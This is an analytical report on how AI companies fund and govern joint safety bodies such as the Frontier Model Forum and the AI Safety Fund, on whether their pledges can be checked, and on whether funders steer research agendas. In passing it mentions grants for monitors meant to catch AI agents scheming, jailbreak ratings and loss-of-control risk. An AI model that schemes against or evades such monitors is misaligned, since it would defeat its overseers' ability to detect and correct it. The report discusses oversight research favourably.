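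SAFA's planned work includes:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- defining how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The third of these tasks could make older promises much easier to check. If SAFA decided, for example, that "support for safety research" meant a certain share of a company's computing power, an outsider could ask whether the company had provided that share. SAFA would still need a way to respond if the company had not.

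The companies have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers or published a fee formula. 李 reports that they also have not settled who can join or whether SAFA will test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but members of the working group reportedly doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

Without a law behind it, SAFA could not stop an expelled company from selling its models. It could still create penalties by contract, for example by having members pay three years' fees in advance or put down a deposit that they would lose if they broke the rules. SAFA could also withdraw a certificate that insurers or large customers had come to expect. This last option would probably be the most effective, but it would carry the most antitrust risk, because three leading companies would have helped decide whether their rivals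 could win customers.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised a similar concern in September 2026, when he accused the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs safeguards but objected to the way a few companies would write them. Axios had noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

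Hassabis's plan partly responds to this concern by giving the open-source community a voice on the board and applying mainly to the most capable models. 李 reports that SAFA's first assessments are not expected to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though these developers could fall under the rules if their models become capable enough. That would spare them some early costs, but it could also mean that the first members write the rules before the others have any say.

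Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on the US government to set formal standards and create a regulator. This suggests that OpenAI sees SAFA as something to build while it waits for the government to act, or alongside a government body.

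Cohere later joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that six governments and ten AI companies backed in November 2026. The companies committed to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings of danger, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out that it is not clear how anyone would enforce these commitments. Cohere's signature fits Gomez's argument, since governments helped shape the declaration and smaller companies signed it too.

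Someone who had worked with the FMF made a more basic criticism, according to 李. This person doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body. The FMF's history gives that view some support, since three of its four founders are now planning a second organisation for tasks that overlap with the FMF's, including shared standards and the reporting of safety problems. The new body would be worth the extra cost if it could enforce its decisions.

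SAFA does not appear to have launched as of 6 December 2026. A news aggregator described it as already running in October, but no company announcement or established news outlet seems to have confirmed this. The companies' target of late 2026 or early 2027 has not yet passed.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", calls for action from companies instead of money. Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both belong to the FMF, did not sign.

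The accord sets out four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes in detail. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team should make sure this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

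Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Martin, who used to negotiate enforceable national security agreements with companies, judged it by the legal standard for those agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Martin objected in particular to the signers' statement that they "believe each company should" adopt the controls, because nobody can prove that a company has broken it.

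Near the end of the accord, the signers state more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". If the FTC brought a case, it would probably rely on that sentence more than on the earlier one. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* regards possible FTC action as a strength of the accord, since a public promise gives the agency something to enforce. But it warns that the accord does not define "robust" controls or limit the sanctions the government could use. The accord would not bind a future company that never signed it.

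The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to several at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | Commitment | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Ask who leads it and how many people it has |
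| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Ask for the auditor's name |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Read the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Difficult unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check the company's compliance | Ask for the date of the meeting |

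These promises are easier to check than most consortium pledges, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January 2027 or it does not. The dates are also public and the same for all six companies, so a company that falls behind will stand out.

However, the deadlines mostly concern the start of the work. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and the companies have said only that they "will aim" to hold the board meetings on time (CNA, 2026). A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it little access and still meet the deadline. The minimum standards are internal, so a company may also have considerable freedom to set its own requirements.

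The accord does not create a shared fund, which reduces one kind of free riding. Each company pays for its own team and auditor, and it gains directly if they prevent an expensive failure. But the public and the rest of the industry also benefit, so a company may still spend less than would be best for everyone. Martin argues that companies will move resources from capability to safety only if the cost of safety failures exceeds the cost of falling behind. The companies were given deadlines at the December meeting, but no fines or other penalties for missing them.

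## How can anyone tell whether a pledge was kept and added anything?

A company can pay every dollar it promised and still add almost nothing to AI safety. To judge a pledge, an outsider needs to know whether the company paid, whether the consortium spent the money on safety research, whether the research was good, and whether the company would have done the same work anyway. These questions require different records.

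| Question | Records that would answer it | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company pay? | Signed agreement, audited accounts, Form 990 | Form 990, which gives totals but not each company's share |
| Did the money go to the stated purpose? | Audited accounts, Form 990, list of grants with amounts | Form 990 and the names of grantees |
| Did it produce useful research? | Papers, tests and datasets, and evidence that other people use them | Most papers, but not results that could help an attacker |
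| Would the work have happened anyway? | The company's safety budget and plans from before and after the pledge | Almost nothing |

### Payment, purpose and results

A signed agreement states what a company owes, and the consortium's accounts show what the consortium received. Outsiders cannot see the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) agreements, but its *Form 990* shows that members still owed it money in June 2024. The form does not identify those members, and a business association does not have to name the companies that pay it.

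Charities face stricter rules in some states. California requires charities with revenue of at least $2 million a year to have their accounts audited and let the public see them. That rule should cover the Partnership on AI, which is based in San Francisco, but it does not apply to business associations.

An outsider can use a pooled fund's grants to estimate how much its funders have paid in. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) has awarded more than $9.2 million, so its funders have probably paid in at least that much. Two of them, the Packard and McGovern foundations, are private foundations and must list every grant they make in a public tax return. Subtracting their payments from the fund's $12 million would narrow the range for what the companies gave. Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences also contributed, but their shares would probably be harder to trace.

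Tax returns also help show what the money was for. A US non-profit has to list each domestic organisation it gave more than $5,000 and the amount it gave. Once the FMF files the return covering its 2025 grants, outsiders should be able to see how much each American recipient got. The public form gives only a region for foreign recipients, so the University of Toronto's grant may be harder to identify. These details don't help much if the stated purpose is as broad as the FMF's "safety efforts".

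The usefulness of research is partly a matter of judgement, and the number of papers is a poor measure of it. It is better to check whether anyone relies on the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used SecureBio's virology questions in published safety tests of their models, which is good evidence that this AISF grant paid for something developers wanted. A study that finds no danger can also be valuable, even if nobody builds on it.

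### What would have happened anyway?

Additionality is how much more safety work exists than would have existed without a contribution. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, gives $5 million to a joint fund and cuts its own safety research by $4 million to help pay for it. Larkfield can truthfully announce a $5 million contribution, but total spending on safety has risen by only $1 million.

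How much Larkfield's pledge added depends on what Larkfield would have spent without the fund, and last year's budget may be a bad guide to that. Suppose Larkfield spent $20 million on its own safety research last year. This year it spends $16 million on its own research and $5 million on the fund, for a total of $21 million.

| What Larkfield would have spent this year without the fund | What it did spend | Effect of the fund |
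|---|---|---|
| $20 million, the same as last year | $21 million | $1 million more |
| $16 million, because it had already planned to cut | $21 million | $5 million more |
| $26 million, because it had planned to expand | $21 million | $5 million less |

The public record would be the same in all three cases. Even Larkfield's managers might not know which one is true, since they may never have decided what the year's budget would have been without the fund.

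Dollars are also an imperfect measure of safety work. Larkfield might have kept the results of its $4 million of in-house research secret, while the fund's grantees publish theirs. In that case, other companies gain much more than $1 million of research. But Larkfield's own staff can study its unreleased models, and outside researchers usually can't.

The same question applies to recipients. SecureBio might have found another donor for its virology test if the AISF had turned it down. The evidence that a grant added something is stronger when the fund had more good proposals than money, as the UK's Alignment Project did. OpenAI's grant to that fund very likely paid for projects that would otherwise have been delayed or needed another funder. But OpenAI could have cut its own spending on alignment research by the same amount, and its published figures would not show it.

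### SEMATECH and the research its members stopped paying for

The best-known attempt to measure this effect concerns computer chips. In 1987, 14 American chip-makers formed a research consortium called SEMATECH because they were losing ground to Japanese rivals. Its budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the US Department of Defense paid just under half.

SEMATECH charged each member dues of 1% of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

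| Yearly semiconductor sales | Dues | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

SEMATECH's members lent people as well as money, and small firms complained that they could not afford the minimum contribution or spare their best engineers. About 220 of the 400 technical staff came from member firms, and each stayed at the laboratory in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. SEMATECH could therefore count its members' research help in people and months, but the FMF does not publish such a count.

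Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether the chip consortium SEMATECH led its members to spend more or less on research. They collected the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American chip companies, including six of SEMATECH's founding members. For each company and year, they divided research spending, including SEMATECH dues, by sales.

Members spent 10.5% of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. But many of the non-members were young firms that spent heavily on research before they had much to sell, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each firm's age, its usual level of research, its spending the year before and industry-wide conditions in each year.

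After these adjustments, SEMATECH membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales, which means its additionality, measured in dollars, was negative. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a fall of 1.4 percent of sales, near the middle of that range, comes to about $300 million a year.

That could be good news or bad news. Irwin and Klenow tested two ideas about what a consortium does:

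- Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members promise one another to fund research that helps the whole industry and that each would otherwise leave to its rivals. Total spending should rise, by at most the 1% of sales that members pay in dues.
- Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same work. Total spending should fall, while everyone knows as much as before.

A simple formula shows how sharing could produce such a large fall. A firm's useful research is

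own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' dues

Here λ is what the government adds to each dollar of dues, and θ is how much a dollar of joint research is worth to a firm compared with a dollar of its own. If 14 equal firms each pay 1% of sales in dues and the government matches them dollar for dollar (λ = 1), the joint budget equals 28% of one firm's sales. If θ is only 0.1, this research is worth 2.8% of sales to each firm. Each can then cut its own research by 2.8% of sales, pay 1% in dues, and have the same amount of useful research while spending 1.8% of sales less. That reduction matches the largest of the estimated falls.

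The same drop in spending would appear if the joint research were useless and managers used membership as an excuse to do less. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring what the firms learned. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity, but it varied too much from year to year for them to draw a conclusion. Members' profits rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points of sales relative to those of non-members. This fits with research having become cheaper, but a firm that neglects research can also look more profitable for a few years.

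Irwin and Klenow thought sharing was the better explanation. They also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending, and five replied. Three said it had no effect, so each dollar of dues replaced a dollar of other research. Two said they spent less because their research had become more efficient.

The study has clear weaknesses. Firms chose whether to join, so members may already have been on a different path. The study also compares members only with non-members, and SEMATECH may have changed non-members' spending too. A later reassessment, *SEMATECH Revisited*, described the effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. That seems a little harsh, since the main estimates are more than two and a half times their standard errors. A bigger concern is that the estimates cover six of the 14 founding members and leave out giants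 such as IBM and Motorola.

AI companies could save money in the same way. Suppose six developers would each spend $1 million on a biology test, but instead build one together for $2 million. Spending on safety falls by $4 million without making anyone less safe. It then matters whether the companies spend the $4 million on other safety research or on making their models more powerful.

Nobody could repeat the SEMATECH study for the FMF with public data. Listed companies report their total research spending but do not list safety separately, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the FMF's first three years. There are also few comparable developers outside the FMF. The nearest substitute is a count of published safety papers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists 22 papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. The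 three companies evidently did not stop publishing safety research when they began to fund the FMF. But they grew enormously in those years, and they might have published more without the FMF.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In 2023, OpenAI promised its new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July of that year, spread over four years. No consortium was involved, but the promise shows how hard it can be to check even a pledge that includes a number.

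The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team had never received the promised computing power, according to people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of the reporting, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips that run AI models, and its allocation never came close to 20%.

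A more precise figure emerged almost two years later. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised an investigation by *The New Yorker* that found the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

The evidence that OpenAI fell far short is fairly strong, since several reports agree and Leike complained under his own name. How far short is less certain, because the promise had no published baseline. OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured in July 2023. A percentage also changes meaning as a company grows, as an invented example shows:

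- In July 2023 a company has 1,000 chips and promises a safety team 20% of them, or 200 chips.
- By the next spring it has 4,000 chips, and the team is using 60.
- The team has 1.5% of the company's current chips, or 6% of the number it had when it made the promise.
- If the company had kept its promise in full, the team would have 200 chips, which is only 5% of the current total.

The "20%" in OpenAI's promise and the "1–2%" in the later reporting may be shares of different totals, so the gap between them is probably smaller than it looks, though still large.

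The pledge covered four years and OpenAI published no schedule, so it could have given the team very little in the first year and said that most of the computing power would come later. It also did not say whether safety work by other teams would count. The age of the hardware matters too, because an old chip can take several times as long as a new one to run the same experiment.

OpenAI could have settled most of this with a short annual statement giving the number of chip-hours it promised, the type of chip and the number of hours the team used. If the company wanted to hide its total capacity from rivals, an auditor could have checked the figures and published only the percentage. Instead, the public learned what had happened from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, too late to help the team.

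### Scorecards for voluntary commitments

Researchers have also tried to check many promises at once. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects from testing models to research on risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no tests. They searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each test with enough evidence. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team discussed the rest.

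On average, the companies passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%.

The six FMF members took the top six places, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself explains a little of this gap, because two of the 30 tests cover sharing information with rivals and belonging to a forum that circulates warnings about risks, and members earned these points largely by belonging to the FMF. Without those two points, their average would still be about 68%. Most of the gap probably reflects the kind of company that joins. The FMF admits only developers of advanced models with a record on safety, and such companies had reason to publish more about their models anyway.

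The scores are a poor guide to research funding. On the test for "advancing AI safety research", a company passes if it produces research or builds tools for safeguards and safety tests. Twelve of the 16 companies passed. Scale AI earned the point with a single benchmark, and OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Under these rules, a company that released a free software tool would pass, but one that gave $50 million to universities and published nothing itself might fail.

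Small scoring choices also affect the results. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference matches the effect of one scoring decision about Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir gets full marks on this commitment in the detailed results because it does not appear to develop frontier models and so has no weights to protect.

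A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since the company may have kept it without publishing evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, and especially whether they changed anything because of it. Outsiders would then have at least the company's own answer on additionality. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done.

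For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted 37 indicators into six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged the grades. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator.

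| FMF member | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, mid-2026 | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 46 |
| Google (DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | C | 40 |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | Not counted |
| Amazon | 67% | Not graded | Not counted |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | 9 |

A company can get a good result on one scorecard and a mediocre one on the other because the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step towards a promise. The Index's experts judged whether a company's precautions were good enough for the dangers it faces, and no company scored above D+ for preparing to control highly capable AI.

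The Index has more information about funding, because one of its indicators covers support for outside research. It recognises OpenAI for giving $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and for a programme that offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits to use its models. It also recognises Anthropic for offering similar credits and for running a four-month fellowship that provides researchers with pay and a mentor. The Institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta.

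Google DeepMind's entry is the largest, at $5–15 million a year for a safety research fund. The entry warrants caution because the Institute's link leads to a third-party grant directory rather than to Google. The Institute also says it could not independently verify the companies' own claims.

None of the entries on outside research mentions the AI Safety Fund, although three of the companies helped pay for it. The Institute does not explain why. One likely reason is that nobody knows how much each company gave, so the contribution is hard to credit to any of them. If so, the founders have received less recognition because they announced a single total.

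Two of the Index's indicators give companies credit for supporting the Institute's own projects: one for answering its survey, and one for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. These indicators have little to do with whether a company keeps its promises, but they are a small part of the Index.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework said that in certain cases "we would put on hold further deployment or development". The second version said only that the company's response might involve a pause, and the April 2026 version contains no such commitment.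 Someone who compared the company's conduct only with the current text would find nothing wrong, so a fair check has to start from the original wording and its date.

### The sums beside the companies' revenue

The FMF's budget is tiny compared with its members' revenue. Between July 2024 and June 2025, it took in $3 million, while Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had revenue of about $1.5 trillion. Even if these four companies paid all of the FMF's fees, they gave it only about $2 for every $1 million of their revenue.

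If each member paid the average fee of $500,000, the burden varied a great deal.

| Company | Revenue, July 2024 to June 2025 | Fee per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $670 billion | $0.75 |
| Alphabet | $371 billion | $1.35 |
| Microsoft | $282 billion | $1.77 |
| Meta | $179 billion | $2.80 |

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024. The same fee would have cost it about $135 for every $1 million of revenue, or 100 times as much as it cost Alphabet.

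The AI Safety Fund looks larger but still small. Alphabet and Microsoft, which helped launch it in 2023, had combined revenue of about $535 billion that year. If those two had paid the whole $12 million, it would have cost them about $22 per $1 million of that year's revenue, and the fund has lasted several years.

SEMATECH asked for far more. Under its formula, a company with at least $1.5 billion in relevant sales owed the maximum of $15 million. At that rate, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would together have paid the FMF $60 million in a year, 20 times its actual revenue. However, SEMATECH ran its own laboratory, while the FMF mostly writes guidance and brings experts together, which costs much less.

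These ratios are a reasonable guide to how much a company gave up, but they don't measure the value of the research well. The cost of writing 322 good virology questions does not depend on Amazon's sales, and if the questions help a developer notice that a model is dangerous, they could be worth many times what they cost. Fees also leave out each company's own safety research and the staff it lends. A new organization can also spend only so much money. In its first year the FMF spent about half of what its members owed it, so a budget ten times as large would probably have gone mostly unspent.

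Comparing the money available with the good work that went unfunded is more informative. The AI Safety Fund rejected most applicants in its second round. Another ten grants of that round's average size would have cost about $4.7 million, or roughly $3 for every $1 million of the four large companies' yearly revenue. The reviewers could say whether ten more proposals deserved the money, but the FMF has not published their scores.

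## Does paying decide what the group works on?

The companies that pay for the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have the formal power to choose its subjects, and its work suits them fairly well. It focuses on how outsiders might misuse or attack AI models, and much less on how the companies' ordinary products affect people. This is not strong evidence that the companies steer the work, because several innocent explanations would lead to a similar agenda.

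A funder can influence which topics researchers study without influencing their results. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, pays a university to test whether its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. If Larkfield presses the researchers to leave out a bad score, it distorts the result. If it chose that study because it didn't want anyone to examine how the chatbot affects lonely teenagers, it has influenced the topic, even though every published number may be correct. Peer reviewers might notice a distorted result, but they don't see studies that were never funded.

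### Eight ways to shape an agenda

| Route | How funders can use it | The FMF's arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the charter | Founders fix the purpose before anyone else joins | The four founders arranged the charter, governance and funding |
| Board seats | Directors oversee plans and budgets | Each member firm appoints one director |
| Admission rules | Existing members decide who gets a say later | Only firms that can build frontier models or deploy them at scale qualify |
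| Choice of workstreams | Staff and experts spend their time on the chosen subjects | Biology, cyber threats, AI security, safety frameworks and nuclear threats |
| Wording of grant calls | Researchers write proposals to fit the call | The AI Safety Fund (AISF) suggested 15 research areas in its second round |
| Selection of grantees | Whoever picks the winners can favour some subjects | An outside administrator ran the fund at first; the FMF now does |
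| Data and model access | Researchers study what they can examine | The fund mostly required work on models already in use |
| Threat of leaving | A firm can take its money and experts elsewhere | Six firms pay the running costs; there is no well-known case of a threat |

The founders had the most freedom at the start. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, they also promised an Advisory Board, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide strategy and priorities. The Forum repeated the promise in October 2023 and in 2024 still expected a "global advisory board" to inform its work. It no longer mentions one in describing its governance, and its news list includes no appointments to one. It may have dropped the idea or replaced it with informal advice. An advisory board would not have had the final say, but its members could have complained in public if the companies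 ignored them.

The companies have also narrowed the FMF's purpose. The launch announcement Anthropic published listed four aims, including support for using AI to address society's biggest challenges. The FMF's three current mandates are best practices and standards, scientific research, and information sharing. Dropping the fourth aim probably helped, since a body that promotes AI's benefits may find it harder to be frank about its dangers.

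None of the five voting directors counted in the FMF's first tax return was independent of both the FMF and its funders. Four worked for member companies, and the fifth was apparently the FMF's own executive director, Chris Meserole. Siviq's copy of the return counts the four as independent, which could easily mislead a reader, because for tax purposes the term roughly means that the FMF did not employ them or pay them significant sums.

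Each director signs a conflict of interest statement every year, and some must disclose their financial interests and family ties. This would help if a director owned shares in one of the FMF's suppliers, but it does little about every company director's interest in protecting their employer's business. The FMF also reported that it had no whistleblower policy in its first year, though it may have adopted one since.

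Member firms can influence the FMF's results through its publication process, too. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page explains that experts review all material before release because some of it could help attackers, and its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page describes a similar check. Both checks are sensible, but neither page names the reviewers. If they held back a finding because it embarrassed a member, an outsider would probably not know.

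Anyone can comment on the Frontier Model Forum's new method for rating jailbreaks, but the Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members". Those members sell the models whose jailbreaks will be rated, so they have an interest in which flaws count as serious. The Forum does plan to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. If it publishes those tests in full, outsiders will have a good way to check the method.

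### The board, the workstreams and the grants

The Frontier Model Forum listed six board members in its latest annual report.

| Company | Director's job title |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
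| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

None of these titles clearly describes a working scientist. People in such jobs know which dangers worry governments, and they may prefer projects that help their companies in talks with regulators. Job titles are weak evidence, though, because directors can ask their companies' scientists for advice. The directors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI also publicly endorsed the jailbreak method on their companies' behalf, so they both oversee the FMF and speak for its funders.

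The Frontier Model Forum published 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates between October 2023 and July 2026. Sorted by title, they cover these subjects:

| Main subject | Publications |
|---|---|
| General methods for testing models and managing severe risks | 10 |
| Biological risks | 5 |
| Cyber threats and the security of AI systems, including model copying | 5 |
| Nuclear security | 1 |
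| Weapons and cyber tests in several languages | 1 |
| Information sharing and incidents | 1 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 1 |

No title mentions bias, privacy, jobs, misinformation, copyright, or the effects of chatbots on children or mental health. Some of the general reports may discuss these subjects, but none of the workstreams is about them. This is a little odd, because the Frontier Model Forum requires applicant firms to acknowledge societal risks and support independent studies of AI's effects on society.

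The FMF also leaves gaps within its stated focus on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Chemical threats have no workstream or publication of their own, although the FMF answered a US government request about chemical and biological AI models in December 2024. The FMF also gives little space to the danger that an AI system might escape human control. It has no workstream on the subject, though it includes "model autonomy" among the abilities that its members may warn one another about, and it published a brief on monitoring models' reasoning in January 2026.

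The AI Safety Fund has covered a wider range. It published three calls for its second round:

- The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity suggested six areas. They included tests of whether models could help someone obtain a pathogen, and ways to make a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge.
- The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call suggested four, including forecasts of AI's effect on attacks and tests of phishing and other tricks that exploit people.
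- The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents suggested five. One was "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check themselves. Another was proving whether images, audio, video or text came from AI.

All three calls also welcomed other relevant topics within their subject, so the lists did not strictly limit applicants. The eligibility rules were tighter. Projects had to finish within a year and stay within a budget of $500,000 or $600,000. A one-year limit suits a field in which models quickly go out of date, but it rules out a three-year study of how chatbot use affects people. Projects also had to concern frontier models, and the calls linked to the FMF's own definition of the term, though the biosecurity call also accepted work on specialised tools for biological design.

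Of the 11 grants that the Frontier Model Forum announced, four appear to concern biology, three cybersecurity, and three the oversight or behaviour of AI agents. The remaining grant, to FAR.AI, concerns attacks on models. None of the titles mentions AI-generated media. The fund had asked for proposals on it but may have received few good ones.

Some of these projects could embarrass the companies that helped pay for them. Apollo Research's monitors could catch the funders' agents scheming, and FAR.AI could find that the funders' models are easy to attack. A fund that existed mainly to protect its donors would probably not have supported either project.

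The FMF's work on adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of rivals' models, fits its members' commercial interests most closely. The FMF published a brief on distillation in February 2026, and its executive director stressed the issue to a House subcommittee four months later. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that efforts to secure US critical infrastructure would be ineffective without parallel action on distillation. He warned that copied models lack safeguards and that foreign rivals could use distillation to strengthen state-linked hackers.

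Both concerns are plausible, but "ineffective" is too strong. A water company that installs security updates is safer whether or not anyone copies a model. The FMF has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures. An industry body can still influence lawmakers by choosing which threats to emphasise, and model copying costs the FMF's members money.

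### Innocent explanations

The severity of the risks explains much of the agenda. An engineered virus could kill millions of people, which a biased hiring tool could not do. Governments also ask about these dangers. All five of the FMF's formal public comments went to US government bodies, on subjects including the misuse of AI models and the security of AI agents.

Severity does not fully explain which risks get a workstream. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) acknowledges that physical barriers and mature security systems "substantially mitigate" AI-related risks to nuclear materials and facilities. Nuclear threats still have a workstream, while loss of control, which many researchers consider at least as serious, does not.

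Expertise is a weaker explanation. The companies employ excellent security engineers, so cybersecurity is a natural subject for them. But they had to bring in outside specialists for biology and could do the same for child psychology. They also have records of how hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, which is better evidence about everyday effects than almost anyone else has.

Antitrust law keeps the FMF from coordinating prices or release dates. But a shared test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would carry about as little antitrust risk as a shared biology test, so the law does not explain why there isn't one.

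The FMF may also leave some subjects to other organisations, since with $3 million a year it has good reason to specialise. The Partnership on AI has guidelines for AI-generated media, and MLCommons builds a general benchmark for AI risk. In 2023, the FMF named both as organisations it wanted to work with.

The AISF's philanthropic donors may also have had their own preferences. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has supported work on catastrophic risks for many years, so the fund's focus on extreme dangers could have come from him as easily as from Microsoft.

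What the group works on probably depends most on what six competitors can easily agree on. No member has reason to expect a virology test to make it look bad. A study of teenagers and chatbots would worry a company with a popular consumer app far more than one that sells mainly to businesses, and the first company's director might object. After a few such objections, staff would learn to propose virology, so the companies would influence the agenda without anyone having to give an order.

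The FMF reported in its first tax return that its board keeps minutes, which could help test these explanations. If it published the subjects it considered and its reasons for rejecting some of them, outsiders would learn much more than they can from a list of finished work.

### Evidence from other research

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how companies affect the choice of research topics in fields including medicine, food and tobacco.

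- Nineteen compared topics by source of funding. Companies tended to favour research on products and activities that someone could sell.
- Seven used internal company documents. They described how industries had promoted topics that supported their legal and political positions, sometimes reshaping whole fields.
- Ten used surveys or interviews. Researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

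The company documents are the strongest evidence here of motive, but they come largely from industries that ended up in court, which may have behaved worse than most. The comparisons of topics cover more ordinary cases, but they cannot easily show that funding caused the choice of topic, because a drug company may fund scientists who already wanted to study drugs.

Joint funding can redirect attention without changing any result. Three American cigarette companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and Barnes and Bero (1996) found that most of its peer-reviewed projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. This research may well have been sound, but it helped to draw attention away from cigarettes. The companies also approved a separate set of "special-reviewed" projects, which were more likely to concern tobacco smoke and to support the industry's position.

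Medical research provides better evidence about results. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined findings from 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked, and ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that companies choose which questions to study. For example, a company can truthfully report that its drug beat a rival if it tests the drug against a weak dose of that rival. Control over topics can therefore give a funder some control over results.

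In AI, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's methods. For the first version, released in 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla examined the CVs of 135 computer scientists working on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could trace the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58%) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from a large technology company.

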